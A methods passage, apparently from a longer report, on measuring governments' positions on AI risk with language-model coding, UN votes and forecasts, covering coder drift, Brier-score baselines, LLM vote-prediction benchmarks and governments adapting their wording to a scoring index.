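Suppose a new model's scores equal 0.8 times the old model's scores plus 1. A group of states with a standard deviation of 2.0 under the old model would have one of 1.6 under the new model, which would look like convergence even if no state had changed its position. The researcher can convert the new scores back to the old scale by subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.8. To estimate this relationship well, the researcher needs anchor texts, scored by both models, that cover the whole scale. The anchors also have to come from every bloc, because a model may drift only in how it reads one country's diplomatic style.

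Old and new coders should overlap for at least a year, coding the same new texts as well as the anchors. Between changes, the project should keep using the same model versions. Corti and Siraj used dated versions of three models from different companies and gave all three the same sentences. They also saved the raw outputs, because a hosted model may not return identical answers twice, even at its least random setting.

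Recoding old texts with a newer model can also bias the scores. The training data of a 2028 model may cover what a government did after its 2023 speech, and that later policy may affect how the model scores the speech. The data may also include the anchor texts and their published scores. Removing names helps with the first problem, and keeping some anchor scores private helps with the second.

Researchers need to fix the model settings and the analysis before they see the results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from social science with many plausible combinations of model and settings, and used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The labels led to a wrong statistical conclusion in 31% to 50% of cases. A researcher who tried several set-ups and kept the most interesting result could find either convergence or divergence. *What Is Actually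 Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes a useful check in which the model is given several prompts that mean the same thing and researchers measure how closely the codes agree. If "says that AI could escape human control" and "says that people could lose control of AI" give different trends, neither trend is reliable enough to publish.

Ordinary mistakes also matter. Parschan discovered that his software had been ignoring settings it didn't recognise, so the actual runs could differ from the ones he had planned. In the first version of Gara's study, an import error attached 154 of one model's 961 ratings to the wrong parties. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.86 across the nine models with the error and 0.87 without it. High agreement among coders therefore doesn't prove that the data are clean. It doesn't prove that the scores are right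 either, because models trained on much the same text can share a bias. Gara says the method still lacks human validation.

### Combining votes, texts and acts

Votes, texts and acts should each have their own scale. Gara separated what a party declares from how it behaves in power, and found that many of the worst disagreements between models came from scores that had mixed the two. Corti and Siraj found that models placed parties in roughly the same order as human experts did but consistently rated them as greener, which they attribute to the gap between what manifestos promise and how parties govern. A combined score would hide any gap between what governments say about AI and the laws they pass on it, and such a gap would itself be a finding.

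The scales can still share one statistical model, which estimates all of them together and lets them be correlated. For texts, the model might be

text score = stated belief + coder drift + random error

The model would estimate the drift from the anchor texts, and the likely size of the random error from the number of coded sentences. For votes, it would use the ordinal set-up described earlier, with bridging resolutions to link the years. It would place acts such as laws and budgets on the conduct scale and adjust for what each state can afford. If stated belief and conduct move together, a government's laws will help to estimate its belief in a year when it says little. If they don't, the model will correctly give little weight to one when estimating the other.

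A joint model has the advantage of carrying the uncertainty through to the final statistic. The computer draws thousands of sets of scores that are compatible with the data and calculates the standard deviation across states for each set. If the standard deviation falls from one year to a later one in 3,600 of 4,000 draws, the probability of convergence is 90%, given the model. Chupilkin published 90% intervals for the main estimates and marked those for which separate runs of the program had not produced the same answer. A project on AI should do at least as much, and most of its intervals would probably be very wide for the first few years.

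The data should mark changes of government. The Diplomat's *How Did Asian Countries Vote in the 2025 UN Resolution* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a Ukrainian resolution condemning Russia's invasion by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions, while a similar text in 2022 had passed by 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions. The United States went from yes to no after President Trump replaced President Biden. Yes votes fell by 48 overall, so a researcher would also want to know how many of the other governments had changed.

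If the data mark changes of government, the researcher can calculate every statistic twice, once for all states and once without those whose government changed. In the five-state example, suppose the state that moved from 2 to 5 had elected a new government. The standard deviation of the other four still falls, but only from 1.5 to 1.1, so some of the convergence came from the election and the rest from governments that changed their position while in office.

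Markers also help with the smoothing in ideal-point models, which assumes that states move little from year to year. In the earlier example with three votes a year, the estimate moved only 0.36 when the state's true position moved one unit. If the model allows larger moves after a change of government, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the estimate moves 0.83, but it also picks up more of the noise in those years. Past research is little help in predicting which way a new leader will move. Brazys and Panke's *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?* cites both Dreher and Jensen's finding that new leaders side more with the United States and a study that found the opposite.

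### Testing the measure with forecasts

A measure of governments' positions ought to help predict what they do next. Each year the project could publish probabilities for events such as "Brazil will vote yes on the military AI resolution", "India will sign the next summit declaration" or "South Korea will pass a law requiring outside tests by the end of next year", and later score these forecasts against what happened.

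The usual score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = Σ(p − o)² / N

N is the number of forecasts, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. For a vote with three possible outcomes, the forecaster gives a probability for each, and the score is the sum of the three squared errors.

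Scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, and the natural baseline is to assume that every state repeats its last vote. This assumption is hard to beat. Brazys and Panke examined resolutions that returned to the Assembly between 1999 and 2010 and found that states changed position on only about 10% of votes, even counting moves into and out of absence. One diplomat told them, "We take into account what we did last time".

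A forecaster certain that every state will repeat its last choice would therefore have a Brier score of about 0.10. Giving each repeat a 90% chance instead of 100% improves the score to 0.09. Knowing which states change position most often improves it further. In a typical session, the United States changed position on five resolutions, and India and China on three each, while Vanuatu, Tuvalu and several other small countries averaged more than 30. If half of all votes come from states that change 2% of the time and half from states that change 18% of the time, using those rates improves the score to 0.084, without any knowledge of what a government thinks about AI.

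A belief measure has to improve on that figure. The cleanest test is to forecast new votes from each state's last vote, its own rate of change, its bloc and its general ideal point, then add the belief measure and see whether the score improves. The score should include votes that didn't change, because scoring only those that did rewards a forecaster who predicts change everywhere.

Delegations can correct their votes afterwards, as Heraty and Kilby describe, so forecasters need to specify in advance whether the original or the corrected vote counts. They also need to name the data source. The UN Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations General Assembly voting data* (2024) covers resolutions that the Assembly adopted by recorded vote, so forecasts about committee votes would need other records. Forecasters also need to define a country's "last vote" when a text previously passed by consensus.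 In the vote on the UN scientific panel's members, treating the earlier consensus as a yes from every country would have given the wrong prediction for both countries that voted no, the United States and, as AP (2026) reported, Paraguay.

It would take years to learn much from such a test, because the Assembly holds only a few recorded votes on AI each year. Although 193 states can take part in each vote, members of a bloc tend to move together, so ten EU countries switching on the same day is closer to one independent change than to ten.

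Predicting votes also tests measures of governments' positions better than measures of their beliefs. If governments vote with their allies regardless of what they fear, even a perfect measure of whether a government fears losing control of AI might predict its votes badly. Predicting costly actions, such as funding research on whether models can evade oversight, is a more relevant test for measures of belief.

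### Language models as forecasters of UN votes

Researchers have also tested whether language models can predict UN votes directly. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models draft Security Council resolutions from 1994 to 2024 and asked them to vote in favour, vote against or abstain as a particular country's representative.

Of 17,430 votes, 17,020 were in favour, 391 were abstentions and 16 were against, so a program that always answered "in favour" would be right 97.6% of the time over the whole dataset. GPT-4o was right on 92.2% of the votes it was tested on, though the test may have had a different mix of votes.

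Liang and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers within each kind of vote, averaged over the three kinds. Always answering "in favour" would score one third. Their main results list GPT-4o at 0.823 for individual votes and 0.677 for predicting whether a draft passes, but the appendix has these figures the other way round. The appendix is probably right, because the main results also list a simpler model, BERT, at 0.333 for predicting whether drafts pass. That is the score for always giving the same answer when there are three possible answers, whereas a draft can only pass or fail, so the same strategy would score one half.

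GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on individual votes fell from 0.675 for votes before its training data ended in October 2023 to 0.528 for later ones. Its training data may have included some of the earlier votes or text about them, but a handful of votes against could also account for much of the drop. There were only 16 votes against, and if about half were in the test, each would change balanced accuracy by around 4 percentage points. Telling the model who had written the draft raised its score only from 0.677 to 0.684.

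These results are only weak evidence of how well models can forecast votes on AI. Negotiators usually make sure a draft will pass before the Security Council votes on it, and the study has neither a Brier score nor a comparison with each country's previous vote. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and a newer model might do much better. To find out, researchers would have to record the newer model's forecasts before the vote, so that the result can't be in its training data.

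Using a model to forecast what a state will do is also different from asking the model for its own opinion. The models in Chupilkin's experiment gave such different opinions of the same resolutions that if a project used one model's opinions in place of those of missing governments, its results would mostly reflect which model it chose.

### Governments that know they are scored

If an index of governments' positions on AI became influential, governments might start writing their texts with the index in mind. The best evidence that writers do this comes from companies. Cao, Jiang and colleagues studied how American firms changed their financial reports once investors' software began to read them, in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023). Machine downloads of these reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Corporate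 Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

In 2011 two researchers published a list of words that sound negative in finance, and programs that rate the tone of reports came to rely on it. Firms that expected many machine readers then cut their use of the listed words relative to close synonyms that weren't on the list. They didn't do the same with the negative words in an older general dictionary made for human readers. This comparison makes the finding convincing, because firms that had just become more cheerful would have cut both kinds of word.

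The effect was small. When the machine share of a firm's downloads was one standard deviation higher, the share of listed negative words in its text was 0.1 percentage points lower. In a General Debate speech of 1,450 words, that would be one or two words. But a passage on AI may be only 80 words long, and a keyword count could easily depend on one or two of them.

Companies can gain or lose money depending on how software interprets their reports, but foreign ministries have much less reason to try to improve their scores on an academic index. They would have more reason if aid donors, investors or campaigners began to use the scores. Governments already seem to adjust their votes on the resolutions that the US State Department singles out for its report to Congress.

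The same comparison could show whether governments are adapting their wording to the index. The project would publish one list of terms and keep a second list of near-synonyms private. If governments' use of the published terms shifts and their use of the private ones doesn't, they are probably choosing words to affect the index. Another institution could hold the private list and release it after several years so that outsiders can check the work. Coding the meaning of whole passages is harder to game than counting words, but it is still possible to game. Cao and colleagues also link a fall in negative wording to the 2018 release of BERT, a language model that processes words in context.

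A government could also exploit the rule on silence by saying nothing if a sceptical statement would lower its score and silence would not. The project can discourage this by listing the questions each state has left unanswered, and by including texts that a government can't easily avoid producing, such as budgets, laws and answers to its own parliament.

Governments' wording on AI may converge partly because their speechwriters use the same few chatbots. Their speeches could then share phrases, and even lists of risks, that no government chose deliberately, and measures based on vocabulary would count this as agreement. To estimate the effect, researchers could ask those chatbots to draft speeches on AI for many countries and identify the phrases that recur. They could then rescore the real speeches without those phrases and check whether the trend remains.
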